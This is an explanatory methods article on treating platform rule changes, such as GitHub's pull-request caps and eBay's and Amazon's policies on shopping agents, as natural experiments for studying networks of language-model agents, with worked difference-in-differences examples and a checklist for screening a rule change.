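# Using platform rule changes as natural experiments on networks of language-model agents

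## What a rule-change natural experiment is and what it can measure

A language-model agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human input. The person or firm that configures, instructs and pays for an agent is its operator. Operators run agents on platforms, which are services that belong to someone else and have their own rules. For example, agents shop in online marketplaces, post on social sites and propose changes to shared software. A rule change is a dated change in what a platform permits, charges, rewards or technically allows. Researchers can compare what agents did before and after that date, and compare agents the change applied to with agents it didn't, without running any agents themselves.

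Open-source software offers an example. A project keeps its code in a repository, and an outsider who wants to alter the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge or decline. Some outsiders write their pull requests by hand, while others instruct a coding agent, which writes and submits an agentic pull request. On 17 June 2026, the code host GitHub began to let projects cap how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Drafts do not count towards the cap, and a project can exempt contributors it trusts. Pull requests that an agent opens do count towards its user's cap, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

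If an operator's agent has eight pull requests open in a project that now allows three, the operator can have the agent wait, submit only its best work, keep the rest as drafts or try another project. Each choice affects other agents by changing the length of the queues they face in this project or elsewhere. The project receiving the pull requests may use agents too. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects in which a team of agents triages a submission, reproduces the bug, writes a fix and reviews it before a human merges anything. All these agents form an agent network, a set of agents whose actions affect one another, either directly through messages or indirectly through shared queues, prices or other common resources.

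### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a project adopts the cap and then receives 34 agentic pull requests a week (an invented number). To measure the cap's effect, a researcher needs to know how many would have arrived in the same weeks without the cap. That number is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives four more years. Her doctors never learn how long she would have lived if she had received the new surgery instead.

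In the usual notation, Y(1) is a unit's outcome with the rule and Y(0) is the same unit's outcome without it. The rule's effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but the data contain only one of the two outcomes. Every method below estimates the missing outcome from other data.

### Natural experiments, randomised experiments and simulations

In a randomised experiment, the researcher draws lots to decide which projects get the cap. The draw does not depend on how a project would respond, so the two groups differ only by chance, and the researcher knows the probability of every possible allocation.

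A natural experiment estimates a cause's effect without random assignment by the researcher. It uses a change that the researcher did not make and that reaches some units but not others. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018. Evaluators compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there with trends in England, which had no similar policy.

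Authors disagree about how strictly to define a natural experiment. Craig and colleagues accept any event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or groups with different degrees of exposure. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, also requires that the researcher not know the assignment probabilities, and that a factor outside the direct control of the units under study make the assignment partly a matter of chance. She allows other actors to control that factor completely.

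Whether the cap comes from outside depends on the unit of study, because operators have it imposed on them while projects choose it for their own reasons. Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, suggested the cap to the steering committee of GRASS, an open-source mapping package, and recalled earlier talks with colleagues about the project's rising number of pull requests. A study that compares capped with uncapped projects may therefore be comparing projects under strain with projects that are coping. Such a study meets the broad definition of a natural experiment but not Titiunik's. Limits that cover a whole organisation, which GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced in August, could help somewhat, because the maintainers of a single repository may have had no say in them.

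Even an assignment that meets the stricter definition can give misleading results. Titiunik imagines someone who blows a fan at a stack of applications and treats the applicants whose sheets fall to the floor. Chance plays a part, but sheets near the top fly off more easily. If the stack is in alphabetical order, the treated and untreated groups will differ in surname and in anything correlated with it.

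Simulation, at the other extreme, gives researchers the most control. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, built a simulated platform on which language models played both the human users and the AI agents. They used it to test an estimation method, because a simulator can produce the true effect to compare with the method's estimate.

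A simulation lacks the deployed agents and the operators with money at stake, so its results apply only to the extent that the simulated agents resemble the real ones. A randomised experiment uses the real agents but requires the power to assign a rule at random, which outside researchers seldom have. A natural experiment uses the real agents and the real rule, but the researcher doesn't control which agents the rule affects. A platform can partly make up for this lack of control if it introduces a rule by lottery and publishes the odds, which Titiunik calls a randomised third-party experiment.

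### Two basic comparisons

The simplest estimate subtracts the level before the rule from the level after it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Agentic pull requests per project per week (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt the cap | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Projects that do not | 30 | 36 | +6 |

Comparing pull requests before and after the cap suggests that it removed six a week. That estimate is right only if nothing else was changing the number of pull requests. But GitHub puts merged pull requests at about 25 million a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million now, and growth like this can hide a fall caused by the cap. GitHub also released several other controls around the same time. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) lists them, including a setting that restricts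 pull requests to a project's collaborators. Such controls can cause a fall that looks like an effect of the cap.

Comparing the two groups only after the date (34 against 36) is no better, because projects differ to begin with. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agentic pull requests take to resolve. Across the same set of repositories, the between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans.

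Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change among exposed units and subtracts the change among unexposed ones:

(34 − 40) − (36 − 30) = −12

The uncapped projects are used to estimate what would have happened to the capped projects without the cap. Had the capped projects also gained six, they would have reached 46, but they reached 34, which is 12 lower. This difference is an estimate of the average effect on the projects that adopted the cap, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the average treatment effect on the treated. It does not measure the effect a cap would have on projects that did not want one.

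The calculation is easy, but studies go wrong in their assumptions. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover.

Parallel trends means that, without the rule, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can verify this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, but it is more believable if the groups moved together over a long baseline (the record of activity before the rule change). The GRASS discussion suggests how the assumption could fail. If projects adopt the cap because their queues are growing unusually fast, the uncapped projects grow too slowly to stand in for them, and the estimate understates the cap's effect. If projects adopt the cap at the peak of a surge that was about to pass, the estimate overstates its effect. The estimate also depends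 on whether the groups are assumed to change by the same amount or by the same percentage. In the invented table, the uncapped projects grew by 20 per cent, and the same percentage growth would have taken the capped projects to 48, which makes the effect −14.

No anticipation means the rule had no effect before it began. If the announcement of a rule changes behaviour, Baker and colleagues advise dating the treatment from the announcement. For example, if an operator hears of a coming cap and has an agent submit everything early, the "before" figure rises and the later fall looks larger.

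*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting coding agents affects a project's development speed and software quality. It treated the project's first agentic pull request as the start of adoption. A rule-change study would instead measure how agents already at work respond to a new constraint.

### Four quantities to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. "The effect of the cap" is too vague to be an estimand, because a rule can succeed by one measure while having no effect on another. Four estimands cover most of what people want to know about a rule that restricts agents.

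- **Compliance:** the fall in the restricted act, in the place where the rule applies.
- **Displacement:** the activity that moves to another place, form or account because of the rule.
- **Network outcome:** the change in the total result across all the places where the agents work.
- **Recovery:** the return of an outcome towards its old level after the rule first lowered it.

The next table, also invented, shows one group of operators whose agents work in capped and uncapped projects. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses a constant counterfactual that the researcher knows.

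| Agentic pull requests standing open (invented) | Without the cap | Week 1 with the cap | Week 8 with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped projects, excluding drafts | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Capped projects, drafts | 100 | 150 | 230 |
| Uncapped projects | 2,000 | 2,050 | 2,450 |
| Total | 3,100 | 2,600 | 3,080 |

By week 8 compliance is high, with 600 fewer ordinary pull requests open in capped projects, a fall of 60 per cent. Displacement accounts for 580 of these, as 130 are now drafts and 450 have moved to other projects. The network outcome, the total across the platform, is therefore down by only 20 in 3,100, well under one per cent. A maintainer of a capped project would call the rule a success, although someone responsible for the whole platform would see almost no change. The total fell by 500 in the first week and recovered by 480 by the eighth, but the number of ordinary pull requests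 in capped projects did not recover at all, so anyone reporting "recovery" has to say which outcome recovered.

On a growing platform, an outcome can also rise back to its old level while the rule remains just as effective as before. Whether the gap between the outcome and its counterfactual closes is a safer measure of recovery.

A researcher might care less about total volume than about how many useful changes projects merge, and the two may not move together. GitHub expects a cap to make contributors more selective. If operators hold back their weakest submissions, volume could fall sharply with little loss of merged work.

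Researchers in other fields have long found that rules can displace behavior, moving it elsewhere. Craig and colleagues cite evidence from focus groups with schoolchildren in seven European countries that smoke-free school policies had moved smoking to other places. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one repository does not stop a contributor from opening pull requests across hundreds of others.

Two estimands can differ widely in the same natural experiment, as a study of the petition site Change.org shows. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the ten-week gap between the release of an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada and its release in Australia. Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 55 words, an increase of nearly half. The share of petitions that drew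 a comment within 30 days did not change significantly, and the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points. Measuring only the text would have shown a large effect and missed that petition outcomes did not improve. The study concerns people given a new writing aid, however, rather than agents placed under a restriction such as a cap.

### Interference

The third assumption of difference-in-differences is that there is no spillover, and agent networks are likely to violate it. Spillover, also called interference, is the rule's effect on units it does not directly cover, through their links with units it does. In the second table, the uncapped projects gained 450 pull requests because of the cap, so they no longer show what would have happened without it.

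Suppose a researcher applies difference-in-differences to that table, treating the "without" column as the period before the cap. The capped projects lost 600 ordinary pull requests and the uncapped ones gained 450, so the estimate is −1,050. That is impossible, because the capped projects had only 1,000 to lose. The estimate is too large because it includes the 450 pull requests that moved twice, once as a loss to the capped projects and again as a gain to the uncapped ones. With less extreme numbers, the estimate would have looked plausible, and the researcher could not have detected the error from it.

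A cap on one project can affect uncapped projects by displacing work to them. It can also affect them through shared reviewers. If maintainers who look after several projects spend less time on a capped queue, they may clear an uncapped one faster. In a marketplace, when a rule forces some agents to stop buying, prices fall for the agents that remain.

A researcher can respond by choosing comparison units that have few links with the exposed ones, such as projects that no affected operator has ever contributed to, or by changing the estimand. Overman and colleagues define a total effect as the difference between a world in which every unit gets the treatment and one in which none does, including all knock-on effects. This is often the better estimand for a question about a network, because the researcher wants to learn about the knock-on effects, but it is harder to estimate. Their method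 does not require knowing which accounts are human or who interacts with whom, but it does require randomly assigned treatment, which a platform's rule change rarely provides.

### Why rule changes appeal, and why agents are a hard case

Rule changes alter the incentives or options of working agents without any intervention by the researcher. In *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) attribute the appeal of natural experiments to events that are difficult or impossible to manipulate experimentally. A large platform's rules are similarly hard for an outsider to change. A rule change also has a date, which cleanly separates the period before it from the period after. Titiunik considers this separation an advantage over ordinary observational studies because researchers can test their assumptions on the earlier period. For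 example, an apparent effect that begins months before the rule change indicates a problem with the comparison.

The effect of a rule change is harder to interpret for agents than for people because an operator can rewrite an agent overnight. If an agent stops submitting to a capped project, the model may have adjusted after reading the refusal, or the operator may have edited one line of its instructions. Both are responses to the rule, so both are part of its effect. The estimate therefore describes the operator and the agent together, and a claim about the agent alone needs further evidence.

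Models also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, the developer of a popular model might release an update in the week of the cap. If exposed and unexposed operators use the same model, the update affects both groups and difference-in-differences removes much of its effect. If they use different models, the update can be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Corpus and colleagues had a similar problem on Change.org. The platform experimented with the tool's prompt during a 27-week test period, and the estimated effects on writing style spiked. The researchers excluded that period because they did not know which users, or what share of them, had the tool. The model and prompt then stayed fixed for the ten weeks they analysed. A study of many operators' agents cannot assume that models and prompts will stay fixed for that long.

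Many agents may share one model and so tend to react alike. On Change.org, access to a tool that used the same model and prompt for every user made petitions measurably more similar to one another. In a rule-change study, such similarity reduces how much information each additional agent provides. When the responses of *m* units correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the units were independent. With 1,000 agents and a hypothetical correlation of only 0.05, that factor is about 51, so the agents provide roughly as much information as 20 independent ones.

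## Screening a rule change before studying it

Seven checks help a researcher decide whether a rule change is worth studying. The change should have a known date, have a cause other than the outcome under study, not coincide with other changes, reach some units and not others, take effect in practice, leave the way agents are recorded unchanged, and affect enough agent activity. The checks are in this order because the early ones need little more than the platform's announcements and a plot of past activity, while the later ones need data on individual agents. A failed check doesn't always rule out a study, but it usually limits what the study can estimate.

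### A known date

A rule often has three dates: the announcement, when operators can first learn of it; legal effect, when the platform's terms start to forbid the act or charge for it; and technical enforcement, when the platform's software starts to block, count or bill. These dates can be far apart. For example, a marketplace such as eBay or Amazon can forbid shopping agents in its terms long before it blocks any.

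Operators may react on any of the three dates, and an early reaction contaminates the baseline. Suppose a marketplace announces a ban on shopping agents four weeks before it starts to block them. The invented table below shows two cases, one in which some operators rush to buy before the ban and one in which some withdraw their agents early.

| Agents' orders per week (invented) | Before the announcement | Four weeks between announcement and blocking | After blocking starts | Effect, using the last four weeks as baseline | Effect, using the weeks before the announcement |
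|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators rush | 1,000 | 1,200 | 700 | −500 | −300 |
| Operators leave early | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | −150 | −300 |

In both cases the researcher should end the baseline on the day before the announcement and report the four weeks between the announcement and the ban separately. A rush can also distort the weeks after the ban, because some of the 800 extra orders might otherwise have come then.

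The check fails if the researcher has to infer the date from the behaviour under study. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* dated adoption from a project's first agentic pull request, which is too late for any project where an agent had already worked without attribution. A study of a rule should take its dates from the platform's changelog or from archived copies of its terms.

### A cause other than the outcome

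A project may adopt a limit because it has just had an unusually busy week. Ordinary weeks tend to follow unusually busy ones whether or not anyone acts, a pattern called regression to the mean. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a project normally gets 30 submissions a week, adopts a limit in a week with 40, and then gets 24. If submissions would have returned to 30 without the limit, the limit caused only 6 of the 16-submission drop.

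The split depends on how long busy spells last. If a project's normal level is μ and the correlation between consecutive weekly numbers is *r*, a simple forecast for the week after one with *x* submissions is μ + *r*(*x* − μ). The example assumes *r* is zero. With *r* at 0.5, the forecast is 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35, and the rule explains 11 of the 16.

Real records can fluctuate much more. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, counted how often one Wikipedia bot undid another bot's edit. In English-language articles, the count rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. If Wikipedia had banned such reverts at the end of 2013, a researcher comparing 2013 with 2016 could have credited the ban with an 87 per cent fall that happened without it.

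To look for this problem, a researcher can line up the adopting projects by their adoption dates and plot the average number of submissions in the weeks before. A bulge just before adoption is a sign of the problem. The best comparison projects are ones that had a similar bulge above a similar normal level but did not adopt the limit. A project that gets 40 submissions every week is not a good comparison, because 40 is its normal level and there is no reason to expect a fall towards 30. Rules that a platform imposes on everyone, on a date it chose months earlier, are less vulnerable to this problem.

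### One change, reaching only some units

If two or more changes arrive together, as happened in the AITRAP arena for agents, the researcher can measure only their combined effect. The researcher should read the changelogs of the platform and the main model developers for the whole study period and list everything that could affect the same agents. A jump on the same date in an outcome the rule could not have affected also suggests that something else changed. Changes coincide often enough that the researcher should decide early whether the combined effect is still of interest.

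The rule should also leave some units unaffected. A rule that applies to every account on the same day may still pass this check if exposure to it varies. For example, a cap of three open pull requests affects an operator who usually has eight open much more than one who has never had more than two. Researchers should measure exposure from records that predate the announcement, since later behaviour may already be a response to it.

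If the units are software projects, the researcher should compare changes within each project instead of levels across projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that projects differ in how often they reject agents' pull requests and how quickly they resolve them.

### Enforcement, recording and volume

A rule that nobody enforces may have no effect, and a researcher who studied it would learn little about how agents respond to a real constraint. If the restricted act continues at its old rate where the rule applies, that is a sign the rule has failed. Exceptions make failure harder to detect. In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to write articles, with exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own writing. A researcher who finds model-written text there afterwards can't easily tell whether it broke the rule. Researchers can still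 study the effect of announcing a weakly enforced rule, as long as they state that this is what they are estimating.

A change in how data are recorded can look like a change in what agents do. AIDev, a public dataset of agentic pull requests, includes labels for type of task. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), the share of pull requests with such a label fell from 66.32 per cent in July 2025 to 1.13 per cent in August. Anyone who used the labels to study a rule that began that August would have seen the number of pull requests for almost every type of task appear to collapse. The paper discarded the labels and sorted pull requests by the files they changed.

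Sometimes a rule changes what gets recorded. If a project bans agents, operators may stop labelling their agents' work, and the count of labelled submissions falls even if the agents carry on. If a project requires disclosure, the count may rise only because operators label more of the work. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) examined wikis that began to require contributors to have accounts, and measured damage by counting edits that someone later undid. Administrators can delete pages that contain only low-quality content, so that damage is missing from the count. If a rule also makes administrators delete pages faster, the recorded damage will fall by more than the real damage. A sudden jump in missing fields, deleted records or unlabelled accounts around the date of a rule change is a sign that the change fails the screen.

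The last check is whether the rule affects enough activity for its effect to stand out from ordinary variation. If a share *s* of activity is exposed and the rule changes it by a proportion *d*, total activity changes by a proportion *s* × *d*. Suppose agents submit 200 pull requests a week to a group of projects, with a weekly standard deviation of 20, and a rule halves submissions from operators who account for a tenth of the total. The total then falls by 5 per cent, or 10 a week. A before-and-after comparison would need about 63 weeks on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if the weeks were independent. If the researcher can identify the exposed operators, whose weekly submissions fall from 20 to 10 with a standard deviation of perhaps 6, about six weeks on each side would be enough.

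### Canada's message fee

Two studies that used sudden changes to examine automated software show how the checks work on real cases. On 1 April 2012, the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which oversaw the country's stock trading, began charging for market messages, meaning trades and order submissions, modifications and cancellations. It had previously charged only for trading volume.

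Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, used the fee to study algorithms that send many messages for each trade. Many of these belong to electronic market makers, who offer to buy and sell the same share and constantly revise their prices. The researchers compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies in Canada's broadest share index, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for expected volatility in the US market. They classified traders by their behaviour in February, so responses to the fee in April could not affect the classification. A trader identifier counted as message-intensive if it was in the top 5 per cent both for total messages and for messages per trade. The 94 identifiers that qualified, out of 3,516, sent 82 per cent of all messages.

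From March to April, these traders' messages fell by about 31 per cent. The market-wide gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades immediately, widened by 9 per cent. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) studied the same fee and found that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by less, about 20 per cent.

The study clearly passes the checks on recording and volume. Its data came from the Toronto exchange's own trading engine, and the regulator, IIROC, requires a separate identifier for every client whose algorithm has direct access to the market. The study also does well on the check on cause, because IIROC planned the fee to recover its surveillance costs and did not set the date in response to trading that March.

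Its dates separate before from after less clearly. The latest figures in IIROC's proposal run to March 2010, so traders may have known of the plan for about two years. Traders began sending fewer messages in the last days of March 2012, so Malinova and colleagues think their estimate of the effect may be too low. Leaving out the last week of March would have been a more practical remedy than ending the baseline before the announcement, which would have meant comparing 2012 with 2010. IIROC sent the first bills in early May, after the study period, so traders could not know in April what a message would cost. The estimate therefore measures the response to an uncertain charge, which may differ from the response to a known one.

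The message fee, about 0.022 cents per message, took effect on the same day that the charge for a typical trade rose from an estimated 2.2 cents to about 5.5 cents. The average message-intensive trader sent 250,000 messages and made about 5,000 trades a day. At those rates, the trader would have paid roughly $55 a day for messages and an extra $165 a day for trades. Most of the added cost came from the trade charge, although traders can probably cut messages more easily than trades.

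The fee also applied to the whole market, apart from some exemptions for registered market makers, so the study had no unexposed group. The average value of trading in each company's shares fell by 24 per cent from March to April. The fee may have caused this, but April may also have been a quiet month. Two facts suggest that the fee was the main cause of the fall in messages. A public chart of US message traffic showed no notable decline that April. The study's averages also imply that the number of messages from all other Canadian traders together barely changed, from about 3.1 million a day in March to 3.0 million in April.

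The rule's indirect effect on ordinary investors is much less certain, because the estimate changed between versions of the paper. In the 2013 version, retail traders' costs from the wider price gap did not change significantly. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2018) reported in a later version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, that retail investors paid 9 per cent more and that the market-wide gap grew by 13 per cent. Both versions put the direct effect, a fall in trades, quotes and cancellations, at 30 per cent.

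### The outages of ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG is a program that finds vandalism on English Wikipedia and reverts it, restoring the page to its earlier state. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the outages as natural experiments and compared how quickly Wikipedia reverted edits with and without the bot. The time to revert almost doubled during the outages. The proportion of edits reverted was also significantly smaller, but the remaining edits were reverted later. In his own note on the study, Geiger concludes that people took over the bot's work and did it far more slowly, which means the work was displaced, in the sense used earlier, to human editors.

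The same checks apply to outages. An unplanned outage has a clear start and no announcement, so nobody can react early. This one also left Wikipedia's edit history, the source of the data, intact. Volume was ample, since the bot made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day in those years, according to figures on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' task tracker. Whether the study passes the check on cause depends on why the bot failed. A broken server would be unrelated to the amount of vandalism, but if a surge in vandalism had overloaded the bot, editors would have been slower that week anyway.

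The study fails the check on reach because all of English Wikipedia lost the bot at once. Having four outages partly makes up for this, since another event might coincide with one outage but is unlikely to begin and end with all four.

### What does not carry over to language-model agents

The Canadian fee applied to messages on all of the country's marketplaces, so a trader could not avoid it by moving to another Canadian exchange. Operators of language-model agents can often move to another platform, and their agents can also change the form of the work, for example by combining several small submissions into one. A 31 per cent fall in the restricted act might therefore overstate the fall in total activity by much more in an agent network than it did in Canada.

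ClueBot NG did one narrow job and resumed it after each outage, so the researchers could compare periods with and without it. Platforms seldom switch a rule on and off four times in six months, and by the time a platform lifts a rule, operators may have moved their agents to a new model. The outages also removed the agent completely, so they show how much the network depended on it but not how it would have adapted to a restriction. In 2011, people took over the missing bot's work. If other agents take over instead, the network could recover faster, or those agents could fail for the same reason as the first.

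### A scoring sheet

The sheet below gives each check two points for a pass, zero for a failure and one for anything in between, including a question the researcher can't yet answer. It includes the two studies' scores as examples. Zeros matter more than the total. A zero for date, cause or recording is usually a reason to choose another rule change or outcome, while a zero on any other check calls for a different design or a narrower estimand.

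| Fill in first | Your rule change |
|---|---|
| Platform and rule | |
| Unit of study (agent, operator or project) | |
| Outcome and estimand | |
| Date of announcement | |
| Date of legal effect | |
| Date of technical enforcement | |
| Other changes in the same period | |

| Check | 2 points if | 0 points if | Message fee | ClueBot NG | Your score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | All three dates are on record and the baseline ends before any reaction | The date has to come from the outcome data | 1 | 2 | |
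| Separate cause | The timing had nothing to do with recent levels of the outcome | Adoption follows a bulge in the outcome | 2 | 1 | |
| Came alone | No other change in the period could affect the same agents | Another change could explain the whole effect | 1 | 2 | |
| Reached only some | Similar units escaped the rule and have few links with exposed ones | Every unit had the same exposure | 1 | 0 | |
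| Enforced | The platform blocked, counted or billed throughout the period | The restricted act continued at its old rate | 1 | 2 | |
| Same recording | Labels, identifiers and deletions worked the same way before and after | The way of counting agents changed on the date | 2 | 2 | |
| Enough activity | The smallest effect of interest exceeds ordinary variation | Ordinary variation would hide even a large effect | 2 | 2 | |

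## Marketplace rules and court orders on shopping agents

A shopping agent searches for products for its operator and may also place the order. In the first eight months of 2026, eBay named such agents in a ban, Amazon set conditions for the agents its sellers use, and two US courts disagreed about whether Amazon could use anti-hacking law to keep another company's agent off its site. The dates of these events are well documented, but each event does poorly on at least one of the other checks. The comparisons below are possible designs, not completed studies.

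### eBay's ban on unapproved agents

eBay posted a new user agreement on 20 January 2026. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old and new wording side by side. The old agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access without eBay's permission. The new one keeps that prohibition and adds examples, including "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. An unapproved agent that broke the rule in February would therefore have broken it in December too. The new wording made the ban explicit and probably better known, but a study can't treat it as the moment when eBay first prohibited shopping agents.

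eBay had also acted before it changed the agreement. A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors may fetch. The file blocks nothing by itself, because a program can ignore it. Morton dates eBay's new restrictions on agents in this file to December 2025, while Steiner (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, places them in the fall. Citing the trade publication Modern Retail, Steiner reports that eBay's file named Perplexity, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies it shut out but admitted Google's shopping bot.

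A researcher should use archived copies of the file to date the change, and end the baseline before it. But a baseline that ends in November misses the Christmas shopping period, which falls between the file's change and the new agreement. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would normally help, but the earlier agents ran on older models.

According to Steiner, eBay's new agreement took effect on 20 January for new users and on 20 February for users who had agreed to an earlier version. A researcher with registration dates could compare accounts opened from 13 to 19 January with accounts opened from 20 to 26 January, and count how many in each group used an agent to buy something between 27 January and 19 February, when the new agreement bound only the later group. People who joined a week apart should resemble each other much more than new users resemble people who have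 used eBay for years.

Even so, the contrast is probably weak. The general ban on automated access covered both groups throughout. eBay also emailed its users about the change in the week it posted the agreement, so people in the earlier group could learn what was coming. If eBay blocked agents by technical means, nothing suggests that it spared accounts opened before 20 January. The comparison would therefore estimate the effect of agreeing to a clause that names agents rather than one that covers them without naming them, and that effect could easily be zero.

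Detecting such a small difference would also take many accounts. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of new users would use an agent in those weeks under the old wording and 0.25 per cent under the new (both figures are invented). With 5,000 accounts in each group, the researcher would expect about 25 agent users under the old wording and 12 or 13 under the new, and would have only a roughly even chance of finding a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. With 20,000 in each group, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

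A researcher could also compare how orders from approved and unapproved agents changed after eBay's ban. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban exempts OpenAI's Operator, which eBay had arranged to try out. But if shoppers switch from an unapproved agent to an approved one, difference-in-differences would count the same orders twice, as it did with the displaced pull requests in the invented GitHub example. Because eBay chose which agents to approve, the two groups may also have been growing at different rates before the ban.

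Shoppers are less likely to switch between national sites. eBay UK has its own user agreement, and *eBay UK User Agreement Update August 2026* (Morton, 2026) describes a revision that took effect on 10 August. If archived versions show that the UK agreement did not name agents in early 2026, the same agents' purchases on the UK site could serve as a comparison. The researcher would also have to check the UK site's robots.txt file, because if both sites restricted agents there at the same time, the comparison would again isolate only the effect of the agreement's wording.

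#### Outcomes on eBay

The most direct outcome is the number of orders that each agent places in a week. However, the new clause singles out orders placed "without human review", so an operator may have the agent find the item and fill the basket, then click the final button in person. Whether or not eBay would accept this arrangement, agents' orders would fall even though agents still chose the products. Also counting the baskets that agents fill would reveal this change.

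Prices would show some of the effect on other buyers. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* (2026) describes the ban as a way to stop bots from outpacing human buyers. In an eBay auction, the winner pays roughly the runner-up's maximum bid, so an agent that loses can still raise the price. If agents bid in only a few auctions, the overall average price would barely change, so the researcher would need to know which auctions agents had bid in.

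eBay could provide the best data, but it was changing how it counted. It told Modern Retail that it was making sure its "reporting tools are updated to reflect this new traffic channel" so that it could measure the results of its work. A rise in recorded agent traffic in early 2026 might therefore come from the new tools. MediaPost also reports that eBay introduced a new attribution model, a set of rules for crediting sales to advertisements, in late 2025. Sales credited to advertisements are therefore a poor outcome for this study, whereas completed orders should be less affected.

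The follow-up period is reasonably long. eBay posted its next agreement on 26 May, about thirteen weeks after the ban reached existing users. *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* (Morton, 2026) lists new sections on livestream selling and shipping but no change to the clause on agents.

### Amazon's policy for sellers' agents

Amazon's rule for sellers is mainly about disclosure. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* introduced an Agent Policy for automated software and AI agents. Agents must "clearly identify themselves as automated systems", follow the policy at all times and stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 February, so sellers had fifteen days' notice.

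The policy affects sellers and the companies that supply their software, including repricers, which adjust prices automatically. Sellers who replied to the announcement were unsure what the policy covered. One asked about software that fetches orders and returns tracking numbers, and another about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. Much of this software may contain no language model, so a study of language-model agents would have to separate them from simpler programs. One seller reported that the link to the new policy led to the wrong page, so some operators may have known a rule was coming but been unable to read it.

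The number of labelled agents is a bad outcome measure because the duty to self-identify changes which agents are labelled. In the invented example below, a tenth of the agents leave, yet the number of labelled agents more than triples.

| Agents working for sellers (invented) | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 200 | 700 |
| Unlabelled | 800 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

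To measure compliance with the labelling rule, a researcher needs a way to detect unlabelled agents. A researcher who wants to know what the agents do could instead measure how often each listing's price changes, which doesn't depend on labels. Repricers react to one another's prices, so this measure could also reveal a network effect. If Amazon stopped one seller's repricer, competing repricers would have fewer price changes to respond to and might change their own prices less often. However, Amazon's terms restrict the collection of prices, so the study would need Amazon's permission or another lawful source.

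Amazon's requests to stop could be more informative than the policy's start date. Each request would affect one agent on a particular day, and agents that had received no request would provide a comparison. But Amazon would probably send requests to agents that had just caused problems, perhaps during an unusual burst of activity, so some of the later fall in activity would be regression to the mean. Researchers would also need Amazon to disclose the dates of the requests.

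#### Mexico and shoppers' agents as comparisons

In the same update, Amazon created a separate agreement for its Mexican store and removed references to Mexico from the agreement for the United States and Canada. Comparing the stores could be useful only if the two agreements have different requirements for agents, and Amazon did not specify in its announcement whether they do.

Mexico would be a weak comparison even if its agreement omitted the requirements. A software company that adds a label to its agent for US sellers has little reason to remove it for Mexican ones, so the rule could change behaviour in both countries. The researcher would need software that only Mexican sellers use, and there may be little of it. The update also changed other terms that could affect the same companies, including restrictions on using Amazon's materials to develop AI.

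Shoppers' agents are another possible comparison group, because they already had similar duties. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), dated 30 May 2025, required them to identify themselves and to stay away if Amazon asked. An agent had to include the word "Agent" and its name in its user-agent string, the text that identifies the software making a web request. The conditions also prohibited agents from imitating human typing or solving CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. A study that dated Amazon's self-identification rule to March 2026 for all agents would therefore be at least nine months too late for shopping agents.

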